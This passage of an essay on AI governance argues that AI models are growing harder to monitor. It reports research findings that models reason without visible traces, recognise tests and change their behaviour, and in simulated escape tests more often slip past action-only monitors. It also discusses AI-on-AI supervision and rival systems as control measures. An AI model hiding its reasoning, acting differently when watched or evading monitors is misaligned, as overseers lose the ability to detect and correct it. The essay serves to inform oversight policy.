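Reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a weaker way to monitor it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had little control over what their written reasoning showed. This was reassuring because a model without such control can't easily hide a plan. That November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* examined this control and models' ability to solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Models that were better at predicting text were also better at reasoning without writing it down, and some kinds of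 further training could increase models' control over what they wrote. Both measures are imperfect, but OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models before release, reached a similar view in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026), which drew on 25 interviews with experts. The paper found that existing oversight methods largely worked, but it identified more than twenty ways these could fail. For example, models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour, and future models might reason entirely in internal states that people can't read.

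On 2 December the institute published results from its own tests. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Models solved more hard problems without visible reasoning. When testers asked models to attempt an escape in a simulation, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions (UK AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

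These findings don't show that the models are behaving worse. Mills (2026) notes in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time. But a government would then have to trust the models' good behaviour with less evidence for it.

The loss would affect some decisions more than others. Ines and a tribunal can check her payment without reading a model's reasoning. People depend much more on monitoring when they can't judge the result for themselves, as with a threat assessment, a long-term budget plan or advice on whether to go to war.

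### What the sceptics have to assume

Industrial societies learned to inspect factories and license doctors, and they may learn to govern AI too. But *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls it naive to assume that the legal order will simply adjust to superintelligence. Adaptation takes time and requires a public that still has the power to insist on it. Robodebt and the Dutch all-or-nothing rule lasted for years after the first warnings. If governments replace their AI systems every year, a correction that slow will arrive after the system has been replaced several times. Adaptation would also be harder once officials depended on the systems they were supposed to reform.

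People may not have to do all the checking themselves, because AI can supervise AI. UK AISI describes it as typical to have one advanced agent monitor another. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that developers could extend this to stronger systems by making each new system only slightly more capable than its testers and having many testers examine each of its decisions. AI supervision can work if the supervisors don't share the faults of the systems they supervise, and if they report to someone who can understand their warnings and act on them. But the same supervision that could keep a democracy's agents honest would also keep a dictator's agents loyal, because it helps whoever gives the orders.

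Several rival systems might therefore be safer than one chain of command. A court, a legislature and an opposition party could each have an AI as capable as the government's, with its own instructions. That would help only if the systems made different mistakes, which today's models often don't. Rost adds that checks that now work separately could fail together, because courts, auditors and voters all need to understand roughly what a government is doing, and an AI far beyond human ability could defeat them all at once. Rival systems of equal ability would partly reduce this risk, since each could expose the others' errors. But when they disagreed, a judge would still have to decide which one was right.

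The last reply is that people should want some things to be permanent. Finnveden and colleagues think it could be good to have an institution that resists every change except a few kinds that people have approved, such as those made through democratic voting or moral reflection. They also note that a government able to prevent any revolution could still let people change it by voting. An AI that protected elections from every would-be dictator might be the best defence democracy has ever had. For this to work, people would have to choose the right exceptions while they still could, and voters would need sources of information that the government didn't control. The rules on who can vote would also have to stay open to change. If countries had made those rules permanent in 1900, women in almost all of them would still be unable to vote.
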